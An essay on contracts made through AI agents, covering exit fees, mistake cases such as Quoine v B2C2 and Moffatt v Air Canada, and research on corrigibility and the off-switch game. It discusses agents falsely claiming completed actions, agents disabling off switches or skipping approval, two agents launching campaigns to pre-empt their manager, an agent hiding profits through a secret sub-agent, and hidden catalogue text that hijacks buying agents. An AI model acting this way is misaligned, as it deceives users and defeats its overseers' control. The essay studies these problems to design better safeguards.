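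A fee that suits both parties may still be bad for outsiders. Suppose that on 5 March a new supplier could make the brackets for $40,000. Being released from the order would be worth $45,000 to the machine shop, so a switch would create $5,000 of value. With an exit fee of $5,000, the new supplier could win the order at just under $45,000. With a fee of $15,000, it would have to charge less than $35,000, so it wouldn't compete. The two firms might still prefer the higher fee if they expect a rival with much lower costs. Under that fee, a supplier that could make the brackets for $30,000 would have to charge just under $35,000 instead of just under $45,000, and the $10,000 of profit it gave up would go to the shop.

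*On the Efficiency of Privately Stipulated Damages for Breach of Contract* (Spier and Whinston, 1995) shows that a buyer and seller can have a reason to set an inefficiently high fee for backing out, even if they can renegotiate. This happens when the seller has to invest and an outside seller has the power to charge more than its costs. If competition keeps the outside seller's price down to its costs, the buyer and seller choose an efficient fee. The paper also finds that a simple legal restriction on the contract can correct the excessive fee, but the standard remedies that courts impose can't.

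## When does a mistake excuse an agent from a commitment?

An exit fee is the same whatever the agent's reason for leaving, but the law sometimes lets a party leave without paying because of a mistake. Whether it should do so depends on who could most easily have prevented the error, whether the other side knew of it, and whether anyone had already relied on the commitment. Making the party that could have prevented the error bear the loss gives it a reason to be careful. A party that knew of the error has a weak claim to profit from it. If nobody has spent or given up anything, the other side loses only the gain it hoped for if the deal is undone.

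The answers differ for different kinds of error.

| Error | Example | Who could most easily have prevented it? | Would the other side know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False belief about the world | The bicycle maker's agent misreads a stock list and orders brackets for a model the company has dropped | The bicycle maker | Not if the order looks normal |
| Wrong instruction | A manager types 10,000 instead of 1,000 | The bicycle maker, or the shop if its ordering system never asks for confirmation | Only if the quantity looks odd |
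| Promise the agent can't keep | The shop's agent promises to send a warning if a press breaks down, but can't send messages on its own | The shop | No |
| Manipulation | Hidden text in an online catalogue tells buying agents to order ten times what they need | Whoever planted the text | Yes, if the shop planted it |
| Harm to outsiders | The bicycle maker's agent promises the shop its customers' injury reports | Either firm | Usually |

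### Trades at 250 times the market price

It is hard to decide what the other side knew when both sides act through software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore and was also its main market-maker, constantly offering to buy and sell so that others could find someone to trade with. According to the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), Quoine changed the passwords for several critical systems on 13 April 2017 but forgot to update its market-making program to match. The program could no longer get prices from other exchanges, so it stopped placing orders to trade ether for bitcoin. Quoine did about 98% of the market-making, and within six days the list of open orders had become abnormally thin.

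B2C2, another market-maker, used a program designed by its director, Maxime Boonen. The program normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. If it found too few, it used a price that Boonen had chosen in advance so that it could keep running. For selling ether, that price was 10 bitcoin per ether, when the market rate was about 0.04.

Two other customers had borrowed ether from Quoine. With so few orders to go by, the exchange's software calculated that they might be unable to repay, and it bought ether for them at the best price available. B2C2's offers were soon the best ones left. In 13 trades, B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin, when it would have received about 12 bitcoin at the market rate.

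Quoine cancelled the trades the next day and took the bitcoin back, and B2C2 sued. Quoine's terms described a filled order as irreversible. A month before the trades, the company had posted a notice on its website that it might cancel trades at an "aberrant value", but hadn't drawn enough attention to the notice to make it part of the contract. Quoine therefore had to argue that the trades were a mistake.

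### Whose knowledge counts

Under Singapore law, a contract is void if one side was mistaken about a fundamental term and the other side actually knew about the mistake. A court can also set a contract aside if the other side should have known and behaved unconscionably. But nobody at B2C2 knew about these trades until the next morning. Quoine asked the court to imagine the traders meeting on the floor of an exchange, where they would have noticed the error. Four of the five judges refused. They reasoned that the parties had chosen to trade through programs and hadn't reserved a right to review the results.

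These judges looked instead at what Boonen, the programmer, knew. B2C2's program was deterministic, meaning that the same input always produced the same output, so its behaviour followed from choices he had already made. They asked whether he knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would accept such a price, and whether he was trying to exploit that. They would also have counted anything he or whoever ran the program learned before the trades. A trader who discovers a fault and leaves the program running to profit from it could therefore lose the profit.

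Boonen first set a much higher fallback price, then cut it to 50 bitcoin and later to 10. The judges accepted that he mainly wanted to keep the program running and protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and that he thought trades at that price were unlikely. At 6.15 on the morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown". The majority held that what he realised after the trades didn't count, and that someone who had planned to exploit a breakdown wouldn't have reacted this way. They also held that the borrowers had wrongly assumed the exchange would work properly, which was a mistake about the circumstances and not about a term of the trades. B2C2 won its claim for breach of contract, although the trial judge had declined to make Quoine hand over the bitcoin itself because its price had risen so much.

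The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, would have let Quoine undo the trades. He proposed asking whether any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have had to conclude that the trades resulted from a major error. Boonen's email showed that he had recognised the error as soon as he saw the trades. Nobody had relied on them, and Quoine could easily reverse them. Mance accepted that the answer might be different if B2C2's program had already resold the bitcoin to an innocent buyer. He pointed out that a mouse chewing through a cable could have caused the same breakdown, and he didn't think Quoine's carelessness justified a loss of perhaps millions of dollars.

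The majority's approach does not suit agents built on language models. Such an agent may answer the same message differently on different days, and no programmer decides what it will offer for a bracket. If only the programmer's knowledge counted, a firm would almost never count as knowing of the other side's mistake. The trial judge expected the law to develop to deal with a computer that might have "a mind of its own".

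An agent may also leave better evidence than Boonen's program did. If the shop's agent writes in its working notes that an order for 10,000 brackets is probably a typing error and then accepts the order, a court could reasonably treat the shop as having known about the mistake. Without such notes, Mance's test is more practical because it depends on the price and the state of the market, which both sides can check.

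### A model law for unexpected actions

UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission that drafts commercial law, has written a rule that resembles Mance's test. Its Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) is a text for countries to enact, and it covers unpredictable systems as well as deterministic ones. Unless the parties have agreed on another procedure, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. But the UNCITRAL text includes an optional exception. The other party can't rely on the action if

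- the party using the system could not reasonably have expected the action, and
- the other party knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected.

BMW Toronto would have had trouble meeting the second condition. Its chatbot offered only about a third too much for a used car, so the customer could believe the offer. He would have had less reason to believe an offer a hundred times as large.

The exception also applies to actions that change or end a contract. If the shop's agent confused two customers and released the bicycle maker by mistake, the shop could disown the release as long as the bicycle maker should have realised what had happened.

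It is less clear whether the exception would have helped Quoine, because the exception doesn't specify when the other party must know, and B2C2's staff learned of the trades only afterwards. UNCITRAL considered adding a rule on how to judge a person's state of mind when a system acts without human review. One suggestion was to look at the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation. UNCITRAL eventually left the question to judges.

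### Price limits, deadlines and confirmation screens

Stock markets can avoid asking what anyone knew by using fixed limits on price and time. FINRA's *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, a rule from the body that oversees American brokers, covers listed shares that firms trade away from an exchange. A FINRA officer can cancel a trade if the price differs too much from a reference price, normally that of the last sale. These are the basic thresholds:

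| Reference price | Outside normal hours | Normal hours, for shares without price bands |
|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 20% | 10% |
| Over $25 and up to $50 | 10% | 5% |
| Over $50 | 6% | 3% |

If a share last sold for $40, for example, an officer could cancel an evening trade at $44 or more, or at $36 or less. Most trades during normal hours can't be reviewed, because a separate system keeps prices within set bands. When 20 or more securities trade at extreme prices within five minutes, the threshold rises to 30%, since cancelling so many trades could disrupt the market.

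The officer should generally act within 30 minutes of learning about the trade, and no later than the start of trading the next day. A Nasdaq proposal published by the SEC (2009), the American securities regulator, would give firms 30 minutes from the trade itself to request a review. Nasdaq also plans to apply its rules on erroneous trades to overnight trading, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Notice of Filing* (2026), which approved trading 23 hours a day, five days a week.

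B2C2's trades were so far from the market rate that they would have failed any of these price tests, whatever Boonen had been thinking. Someone neutral would also have decided whether to cancel them, whereas Quoine had lent the two borrowers their ether, their accounts didn't hold enough bitcoin to pay for the trades, and one of them was urging Quoine to cancel.

A marketplace for agents could use similar limits for standard goods. These limits would work less well for made-to-order brackets, which have no recent sale to compare with. But the two firms could agree that either may withdraw within 30 minutes. The shop would lose very little by waiting that long before ordering the dies.

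A United Nations (2005) convention on cross-border business contracts, in force since March 2013, puts the risk of typing errors on the firm that runs the ordering system. If a person enters something wrong in another firm's automated system and the system gives no chance to correct it, the person can withdraw that part of the message. They must report the error as soon as possible after discovering it and must not have received any material benefit from the goods. An explanatory note from the United Nations (2007) describes this rule as an incentive for firms to add safeguards such as a confirmation screen.

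If a bicycle maker's manager types 10,000 brackets instead of 1,000 into the shop's ordering system and never gets a chance to check the order, the bicycle maker can withdraw the quantity. That would probably cancel the whole order, because an order needs a quantity. The bicycle maker can't insist on 1,000 brackets. According to the note, the shop may rely on the order until it hears of the error, but the article doesn't settle who pays for any dies the shop has already bought.

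The convention covers only errors that people make in messages to the other side's system, so it doesn't help if the manager makes the same slip while instructing her own company's agent. In that case, the easiest safeguard is her own agent, which could notice that the company has never ordered more than 2,000 brackets at once and ask her to confirm.

The convention also doesn't require proof that the other side knew of the error. According to the note, such knowledge is almost impossible to prove when the other side is an automated process. It is easier to prove when the other side is an agent that can recognise an odd order and ask about it, as the shop's agent could by replying, "Did you mean 1,000?"

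### When an agent's words have nothing behind them

A customer often can't tell that a chatbot has made an error. In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, that he could apply for a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying his ticket. The chatbot's answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and flew, and the airline refused the discount.

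Air Canada argued before a British Columbia tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and found that the airline hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. It saw no reason why Moffatt should have checked one part of the airline's website against another, and awarded him C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada could have corrected the chatbot much more easily than each customer could have checked it, and Moffatt had paid for his tickets before he learned of the error.

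Customers are in a similar position when an agent promises something it can't do. *Empty Commitments* studies agents' promises to act after their current turn, which ends when they hand control back to the user. A promise is empty if the agent's tools and the way it runs provide no means of keeping it. An agent without email can't email a summary tomorrow, one that runs only when the user writes can't send a reminder, and one that can't contact staff can't arrange for a colleague to call. Whether a promise is empty depends only on how the agent is set up, so a checker can detect an empty promise as soon as the agent makes it.

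The researchers gave five models 293 requests, such as "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning." They varied the tools available and whether they told the model what it could do between messages. A language model picked out the promises in each reply, and a program compared them with the available tools. A reply failed if it promised something the agent couldn't do with those tools, if it promised something possible but the agent never used the required tool, or if it falsely claimed that the agent had already done something. The table gives the percentage of replies that failed when the model played a general assistant.

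| Model | No tools, limits not explained | No tools, limits explained | Scheduler available, limits not explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 60 | 25 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50 | 30 | 8 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 38 | 21 | 17 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 | 2 | 3 |

With no tools and no explanation, the four smaller models failed in 45.9% of replies overall. They made empty promises in 37.2% of replies and falsely claimed to have completed actions in another 8.7%. GPT-6.1 Sol usually declined openly, but its figures are less reliable because it judged its own replies.

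The rate for the smaller models may be too high for two reasons. The checker flagged some replies that human annotators considered honest, and correcting for this could lower the rate to 31.5%. The researchers also wrote templates for about half the requests, and those requests produced failures 51.7% of the time, compared with 26.2% for requests based on voice-assistant commands. Even at 26.2%, about one reply in four would mislead the user.

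Explaining the model's limits cut the overall rate from 45.9% to 25.0%. Having the model rewrite replies the checker flagged cut it to about 3%. When a scheduler was available, explaining the limits made no difference. Explicitly telling the models to use the scheduler or decline reduced failures by 4.4 percentage points, but it also made them refuse 8.8 percentage points more of the requests they could have handled.

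A company that deploys an agent can catch many promises the agent can't keep before anyone relies on them, while a customer usually can't see which tools the agent has. The company therefore has a weak case for being excused. It may also be able to keep the promise itself. If a shop's agent promises a phone call on Friday but can't arrange one, the shop's owner can still call. If the shop can't keep the promise either, it should pay the customer who relied on it.

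### Deceived agents and harmed outsiders

Suppose hidden text in the shop's catalogue makes the bicycle maker's agent order 100,000 brackets. The shop knows the bicycle maker doesn't want them, so it should bear the cost of any metal it buys for the order.

It is harder to decide who should pay when a stranger deceives the agent. A forged email might convince the bicycle maker's agent that the company has won a large contract, leading the agent to order brackets from a shop that knows nothing about the forgery. The majority in *Quoine* considered a similar case, in which A accepts C's offer because of a falsehood B told. They saw no reason to undo the contract if C neither knew about the falsehood nor had any part in it. UNCITRAL's exception covers interference by outsiders, but it too applies only if the other party knew or should have known that the action was unexpected. This seems fair,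 because the bicycle maker can protect its agent against forged emails and the shop can't.

An agent shouldn't keep a promise that would harm outsiders just because the shop didn't know about the harm or spent money relying on the promise. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent promises to send the shop injury reports from the maker's customers, and the shop pays an engineer $2,000 to prepare to study them. If the customers haven't agreed to share their reports, the agent shouldn't send them. The bicycle maker should repay the $2,000 if the shop reasonably believed the customers had agreed, but not if the shop knew they hadn't.

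Sometimes a firm can prevent the harm and still keep its promise. If the bicycle maker discovers that its bracket design is likely to snap, it can pay for the brackets it ordered and scrap them. Undoing a deal can also harm outsiders, as the DAO reversal did. This is one reason Mance cared whether B2C2 had resold the bitcoin.

### Mistake as an excuse for leaving a bad deal

If a mistake lets a party leave a commitment for free, a party that finds a better offer can profit by falsely claiming a mistake. Suppose the market price of the bracket is equally likely to fall to $4.40 or rise to $5.60 after the bicycle maker orders 10,000 at $5. If the price falls, the bicycle maker can claim that its agent misread something and save $6,000 by buying elsewhere. If the price rises, it can keep the order. The right to claim a mistake is worth $3,000 on average to the bicycle maker, at the shop's expense.

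Some drafters of the UN convention wanted to let people correct an error but not withdraw the message, so that nobody could use a small slip to escape an unfavourable contract. The drafters decided against this because a right to correct would have added costs for the firms running the systems. But the United Nations note warns that the right to withdraw is not "a blank opportunity for parties to repudiate disadvantageous transactions", and that courts are expected to consider how credible a party's story is.

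Stock markets are also cautious about such claims. Nasdaq has told firms that asserting a mistake may not be enough to cancel a trade. Under the FINRA rule, a firm that blames its own technology for a trade outside the price bands must certify that the fault was genuine. Short deadlines also help, because the price has less time to move before a party must decide whether to complain.

An agent's records are weak protection against false excuses, even if nobody has altered them. An agent that places hundreds of orders will probably make small errors in many of them. When a price falls, it could search its records for a real error and cite that as its reason for backing out of an order. The shop could confirm that the error happened, but not that the bicycle maker would have cared about it if the price hadn't fallen.

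A better safeguard is to make the agent pay for mistakes that the other side couldn't have noticed. If the bicycle maker owes the shop $20,000 on 20 March whether it misread a stock list or found a cheaper supplier, it gains nothing by lying about the reason. It could withdraw without paying only during a short agreed window or when the shop should have recognised the error from the order itself.

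If courts always enforced deals that contain obvious errors, an agent could post absurd prices on many exchanges and wait for someone else's software to fail. But if courts always cancelled them, an agent could put a glaring error in its own order so that it could back out later. The shop's agent can guard against this by asking about anything odd before accepting the order. Once the bicycle maker's agent has confirmed the figure, it can't easily claim that the shop should have known it was wrong.

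## Can an agent stay open to correction and still bind itself to others?

Corrigibility lets the bicycle maker stop its agent when something goes wrong, but also makes the agent's promises harder for the machine shop to trust.

Christiano (2017), an AI safety researcher, uses the word "corrigibility" broadly in *Corrigibility*. He wants AI systems that help people correct mistakes they made in building the systems, stay informed about what the systems are doing, and keep effective control of their own resources. A system doesn't have to get this exactly right from the start. If it understands its overseer's wishes only roughly, it still knows that the overseer would like it to understand them better, so it should help the overseer correct it.

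In the discussion that followed, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objected that if humans keep control of the resources, they can override any commitment their agents make. No agent could then trust another more than it trusts that agent's user. This weakens the hope, which many people share, that AI agents will cooperate better than humans do because they can be more transparent. The machine shop might inspect the code of the bicycle maker's agent and find that it never breaks a promise by choice. But the same code would obey an order to cancel, so the shop would still have to guess what the purchasing manager will do.

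Dai saw an example in *April 15, 2040*, a short story about a taxpayer and an AI assistant. The tax authority can no longer keep up with AI-assisted fraud, so it offers a deal in which taxpayers agree not to cheat and the government forgives past fraud and keeps rates reasonable. The deal takes effect if 90% of the taxpayers in each bracket sign. The taxpayer suggests signing and then cheating. The assistant replies that to sign, it must commit never to break the agreement, "not even if you order me to". Dai commented that an assistant that starts out corrigible has to give up its corrigibility to make such a deal.

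The taxpayer next asks about signing the agreement and then switching to a different assistant. That won't work either, because the signed agreement includes a copy of this year's tax return, and once the tax authority has the return, the taxpayer has little left to override. If the agreement had relied on the assistant's vow alone, the taxpayer could have avoided it by switching.

### Binding the principal instead of the agent

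One reply to Dai treats binding agreements and delegation as separate problems. If people can bind themselves by any means, they can then delegate the work to a corrigible agent.

This reply works well for the brackets if a court will make the bicycle maker pay $20,000 for cancelling on 20 March. The manager can still stop her agent whenever she likes, but the bicycle maker will owe the money. The shop doesn't need to know how the agent works, and the bicycle maker could replace it with an employee without changing what it owes the shop. But the reply loses the benefit Dai had in mind, which was that agents could trust each other more than their users do. If the two firms are in countries that don't enforce each other's judgments, the agents' transparency won't help them.

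Another reply is to use escrow, with "a dumb incorrigible box" holding the resources. The manager can't reverse the payment, but she can still stop the agent. If the box fails, the bicycle maker loses at most the $50,000 it put in, whereas an agent that nobody can stop might keep spending. The proof-checking system that Ciliberto and colleagues designed is a much more elaborate version of this box, and it also leaves the agent free to stop working.

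Escrow only covers things that a party can hand over in advance. The shop can't deposit three months of labour, so it would have to deposit money that it loses if it fails to deliver. At 10% a year, keeping $50,000 in escrow from March to June also costs the bicycle maker about $1,700. A competitor whose agent could bind itself without a deposit would save that sum on every similar order, so such devices might not keep corrigible agents competitive on small deals with thin profits.

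The same reply would let an agent make very short commitments that its user can't interrupt, such as during a purchase. This suits a simple swap of money for goods, but the brackets take months. The two firms could break the order into smaller swaps. On 10 March the bicycle maker buys the dies for $12,000. It then collects the brackets in ten lots of 1,000 and pays $3.80 per bracket on collection, so the total is still $50,000. The shop spends $3,000 on each lot and receives $3,800.

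If the bicycle maker cancels before the first lot, the shop has lost only the smaller job, leaving it $3,000 worse off than if it had never taken the order, compared with $15,000 under the original terms. Once the shop starts making brackets, it risks at most another $3,000 at a time. The bicycle maker is also fairly safe, because it owns the dies and can take them to another shop if this one raises its price. But the arrangement doesn't protect the shop's expected profit of $8,000, and some projects have no useful halfway points at which to pay.

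### Giving somebody else the override

Two parties might instead appoint a "treaty AI" to enforce their agreement. Neither would have reason to trust it if the other could override it, so neither could have that power. The person who discussed this with Dai found this a bit scary and imagined making the system answer to a judiciary. The judges would step in only when the system went wrong, so they wouldn't need to be fast or cheap enough to enforce the agreement themselves.

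Two firms in the same country could use the courts they already have. Two rival governments would first have to create a court that both trusted to reprogram a system policing them, and then decide who could correct the court. This raises the original questions again, a problem conceded in the reply. The court could also be too slow. If a treaty AI misread a sensor and wrongly imposed a penalty every hour, it would impose 720 in the 30 days a court might take to respond. The parties could limit the damage by letting the system impose only penalties that a court can reverse.

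Another suggestion is to keep the agent corrigible but require every human party to the agreement to consent to an override. The bicycle maker then couldn't cancel without the shop's consent, which is the ordinary rule on release. But the shop could also veto emergency stops. Suppose the agent malfunctions on a Sunday and begins sending the same order to dozens of other firms. The manager needs to stop it within minutes, but the machine shop is closed. Even if the manager reached someone there, the shop could demand a higher price for its brackets before agreeing. This would be another case of hold-up, with the leverage coming from the off switch instead of the dies.

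The veto should therefore cover what the bicycle maker owes, but not whether its agent keeps running. For example, taking money out of escrow could require the shop's consent, while the manager could stop the agent without it.

### Agents that refuse illegal orders

Somebody else in the discussion proposed that agents be corrigible except when a user tells them to break the law. The bicycle maker could still cancel under this rule, because breaking a contract is not normally a crime. The agent could obey an order to cancel, and the bicycle maker would owe damages, but the agent would refuse to help it avoid paying them.

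That refusal matters because a court order is hard to enforce against a party whose agents will hide its money. Suppose two AI developers agree to share their future profits, provided that both take certain safety precautions. One of them owns a powerful agent instructed to maximize the value of the company's shares. The agent could create a second agent that earns money in secret and pays it straight to the shareholders. The money would never pass through the company, so the other developer would struggle to claim it even after discovering the scheme. The agent might also corrupt the court. A developer that expects either outcome won't sign, even though both companies would gain from the deal.

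One proposed remedy is for both companies to use only agents built to follow the law. A neutral inspector, bound to secrecy, would check each company's agents. Both companies would instruct their agents to treat the agreement as binding on them, and neither could use an AI system against the other in a dispute unless the other had equal access to it. These terms would make cheating harder, but a company could still keep an agent hidden from the inspector.

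Requiring agents to obey the law also has risks. A user might convince an agent that it is in another country, much as people now use software to disguise their location. Legislators would also gain great power over what agents do, which is dangerous under an authoritarian government. A narrower rule, under which agents refuse to defraud the people they have made agreements with in any country, would avoid some of these risks.

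An agent can refuse an order without resisting a shutdown. If the manager tells her agent to move the company's cash out of the shop's reach, it can decline and still let her switch it off. She may then move the money herself or find an agent that will, so the refusal only partly protects the shop.

The same distinction helps with promises *not* to do something. Suppose the bicycle maker's agent promises not to show the shop's die drawings to other suppliers. Switching the agent off doesn't break this promise, but redirecting it might. Engineers could build the agent to accept every order to stop but refuse any order to share the drawings. If it wrongly refuses to share a drawing that the bicycle maker owns, an employee can switch it off and send the drawing. An employee could also send the shop's drawings this way, so the shop would still need the bicycle maker's own promise.

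### Can an instruction rule out later instructions?

The bicycle maker might try to reassure the shop by giving up its power to cancel the order. On 1 March the purchasing manager tells her agent to place the order and ignore anyone who later tells it to cancel, including her. On 20 March she tells it to cancel.

If a manager confirms an order on 1 March and cancels it on 20 March, the agent should normally follow the later instruction. By then she has usually learned more and can take her earlier instruction into account, whereas on 1 March she could only guess what she would want on 20 March. This argument isn't conclusive, because people forget things and somebody may have deceived her since. A better reason is that nobody could correct an agent that never gave priority to later instructions. If it weighed all instructions equally, a manager who had confirmed the order on 19 mornings would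 have to cancel it 19 times just to reach a tie.

An agent can delay a little before obeying and still be corrigible. Every agent takes some time to process an instruction, so ignoring a cancellation for the few seconds in which a payment goes through is close to normal behaviour. Ignoring cancellations for four months is different, because the agent could spend that time buying the wrong parts. There is no natural line between the two. A reasonable limit depends on how much damage the agent could do before it has to obey, so an hour might be fine for an agent that buys office paper and far too long for one that trades shares.

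People sometimes want protection from their later selves. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. But the crew knew the danger and could tell when the ship had passed it. An agent ordered to ignore its manager must judge for itself whether she is giving in to temptation or has found a real problem, and that problem may be a flaw in the agent's own judgement.

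The manager can achieve much the same thing without making her agent ignore her. On 1 March she tells it to put $20,000 in escrow, payable to the shop if the bicycle maker cancels after 10 March. On 20 March the agent obeys her order to cancel, and the shop gets the money. Her earlier instruction still protects the shop because she can't take the money back.

### Why an agent might let itself be stopped

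So far we have assumed that the agent obeys any order to stop, but engineers still have to give it a reason to obey. One possible reason comes from the off-switch game, which Hadfield-Menell and three colleagues introduced in 2017. In the game, an agent is considering an action but is unsure how much its principal would value it. It can act at once, switch itself off, or wait for the principal to approve or refuse.

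Suppose the agent thinks an order is equally likely to gain the bicycle maker 10 or lose it 6. Acting is worth ½ × 10 − ½ × 6 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the manager knows which outcome will happen and always decides correctly, she will approve the order only if it will make a gain, so waiting for her decision is worth ½ × 10 = 5. The agent waits because her decision is based on information the agent doesn't have.

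Waiting is less useful if she makes mistakes. If she decides correctly only 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.6 × 5 − 0.4 × 3 = 1.8, and the agent does better by acting without her approval.

Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, calculate how uncertain an agent has to be before it will wait. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. A principal approves an action worth *u* with probability e^(*u*/β) / (e^(*u*/β) + 1), where β measures how irrational she is. If β is 1, she approves an action worth 1 about 73% of the time and an action worth 3 about 95% of the time. If the agent's beliefs about *u* follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean μ and variance σ², it is willing to wait exactly when

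|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β).

To see why, suppose μ is positive, so acting is better than switching off. Waiting instead of acting changes the agent's average payoff by −E[*u* / (e^(*u*/β) + 1)], where E means the average over the agent's beliefs. This counts the losses that the principal prevents and subtracts the gains that she mistakenly refuses. Agrawal and colleagues show that the sign of this change depends on a second bell curve, which has the same spread as the agent's beliefs but is centred on μ − σ²/(2β). When that curve is centred on zero, the prevented losses and refused gains cancel. Acting is better if μ is larger than σ²/(2β), and waiting is better if μ is smaller. When μ is negative, the same calculation compares waiting with switching off.

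If μ is 2, σ is 4 and β is 3, the threshold is 16/6, or about 2.7. This is above μ, so the agent defers. If it gathers more evidence and σ falls to 3 while μ stays at 2, the threshold drops to 1.5 and the agent acts without asking. It may therefore stop deferring as it becomes more confident, even if its confidence is misplaced.

Hudson (2025) points out in *Corrigibility Transformation* that this argument works only for an agent that is already trying to give its principal what she wants, and may fail when the agent and principal each know only part of the situation. For example, the agent may know that the shop has bought its dies while the manager doesn't, so it might treat her order to cancel as a mistake. The simplest remedy is for the agent to tell her about the dies and let her decide.

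Hudson proposes a way to make agents accept correction whatever their goals are. Almost any goal, including keeping a promise, gives an agent a reason to avoid being stopped, because an agent that is switched off can't achieve it. Suppose an agent gains 10 points for finishing an order and loses 1 for disabling its off switch. If it expects the manager to stop it, it prefers to disable the switch and get 9.

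Hudson's design first gives the agent a way to refuse correction without lowering its score, so it has no reason to disable the switch, which would lower it. The design then scores each action as if the agent had refused, whether or not it did, and adds a small bonus for accepting correction. With a bonus of 0.1, going ahead with the order while accepting any instruction to stop scores 10.1. Going ahead while refusing to stop scores 10, and disabling the switch scores at most 9.1. The agent therefore leaves the switch alone and stops when the manager tells it to. Hudson tested the design in two simple grid worlds, which are far simpler than a market.

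An agent with this design scores its options as if it could refuse any correction, so it may promise delivery in June without allowing for the chance that the manager will stop it. The bicycle maker would need another safeguard, such as standard wording on who can cancel the order and what the shop would then receive.

Hudson's agents accept only corrections that arrive through "proper channels", which a designer can define broadly or narrowly. If the designer required the shop's consent, an order from the manager alone would be improper, and the agent might have a reason to resist it even in an emergency.

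Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* separates an agent's aims and ranks them strictly. Deferring to humans and preserving their access to the off switch rank above success at the task, however valuable the task is. If keeping a promise to the shop is part of the task, the agent would never resist a shutdown to keep it. Truthfulness is also one of the aims. If designers extended it to outsiders, the agent would have to warn the shop, before the shop spent $12,000 on dies, that the agent's principal could stop the agent.

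### Agents that would wait alone but act together

Two agents that would each wait for approval when working alone may not wait when they work together. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two agents each control an advertising campaign for the same firm, under one marketing manager. Each agent can launch its campaign without permission, wait for the manager to decide, or scrap it. If both campaigns run, they share a budget, and the result is worth 40% of the first campaign's value plus 60% of the second's. Each agent expects its own campaign to be worth 0.48 and the other's to be worth −0.48. The variance and β are both 1, so the threshold is 0.5. Because 0.48 is below that, either agent would wait if the other had scrapped its campaign.

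The table gives what each agent expects to gain according to its own beliefs, with agent 1's figure first.

| | Agent 2 launches | Agent 2 waits | Agent 2 scraps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 launches | −0.10, 0.10 | 0.41, 0.03 | 0.48, −0.48 |
| Agent 1 waits | −0.18, 0.39 | 0.39, 0.40 | 0.49, 0.01 |
| Agent 1 scraps | −0.48, 0.48 | 0.01, 0.49 | 0, 0 |

If both agents wait, agent 1 can raise its expected gain from 0.39 to 0.41 by launching. Agent 2 then does better by launching too, which raises its expected gain from 0.03 to 0.10. Agent 1 still prefers launching once agent 2 has launched. Unless the agents choose at random, both launching is the only stable outcome, although both expect to do better if both wait. By launching, an agent prevents the manager from choosing to run only the other campaign, which the agent thinks would lose money.

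Agrawal and colleagues prove that this problem does not arise if the value of the actions together is simply the sum of their separate values. Agents that would wait alone then also wait together, however many there are. But even a small departure from that sum can bring the problem back. Suppose one agent buys brackets, another buys bolts, and having both is worth 0.15 more than the sum of their separate values. If the first agent expects the brackets alone to be worth 0.4, it waits, because that is below the threshold of 0.5. But if the second agent is going to buy the bolts anyway, the brackets are worth 0.55, so the first agent buys them without asking.

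The model doesn't include binding commitments, but the figures in the table suggest that they could make agents more corrigible. If agent 1 could visibly commit to waiting, agent 2 would do best by waiting too, and agent 1's expected payoff would be 0.39 instead of −0.10. But if agent 2 were the first to commit to waiting, agent 1 would launch. A company that runs several agents could avoid the problem by making approval compulsory for all of them. Two companies would have to agree to require it, and Agrawal and colleagues expect agents with different principals to be even harder to keep corrigible.

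### Stopping first and paying afterwards

A principal may want to stop an agent for any of the three reasons Hudson gives for updating an agent's goal: somebody specified the goal badly, the agent learned the wrong lesson from its training, or the principal's wishes have changed. In an emergency, the manager may not know which applies. If she has an unconditional power to stop the agent, nobody has to settle the reason while it is still running. The bicycle maker can compensate the shop afterwards for any promise it breaks.

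The prospect of paying will still affect the principal's decision. In an invented example, letting an agent finish a task costs its principal $3,000, and stopping it costs a party that relied on the task $5,000. If the principal can stop the agent without paying, it does and saves $3,000, but the two parties together are $2,000 worse off. If the principal has to pay the other party $5,000 for stopping the agent, it lets the agent finish.

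Suppose finishing would also cost outsiders 10, perhaps because the agent is about to publish customers' addresses. Finishing would then cost 13 in total and stopping would cost 5, so the principal should stop the agent. But if the principal doesn't have to pay the outsiders, it compares its own cost of 3 with the charge of 5 and lets the agent finish.

| Who bears the cost of finishing | Total cost of finishing | Total cost of stopping | Principal's choice if stopping is free | Principal's choice if it must pay 5 |
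|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principal only | 3 | 5 | Stops, wasting 2 | Finishes |
| Principal and outsiders | 13 | 5 | Stops | Finishes, wasting 8 |

If these were the only two situations and nobody could tell them apart, it would be better to make stopping free whenever outsiders were at risk in more than one case in five. Delaying the payment doesn't change the calculation, because the principal can predict the bill.

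If the principal had to pay for harm to outsiders, it would compare 13 with 5, which would solve the problem. But customers may never find out who published their addresses, and the principal may not have enough money to pay them all.

A court could instead excuse the principal from paying if the principal stopped the agent to protect outsiders, but the principal would then have a motive to invent a danger. Suppose finishing would cost the principal 3, and the court judges such claims correctly with probability *a*. A principal with an honest claim expects to pay 5(1 − *a*) if it stops the agent, so it does so if *a* is above 0.4. A principal with a false claim expects to pay 5*a*, so it is deterred only if the court is right more than 60% of the time. If finishing cost 4, the court would have to be right more than 80% of the time, because a false claim would save the principal more.

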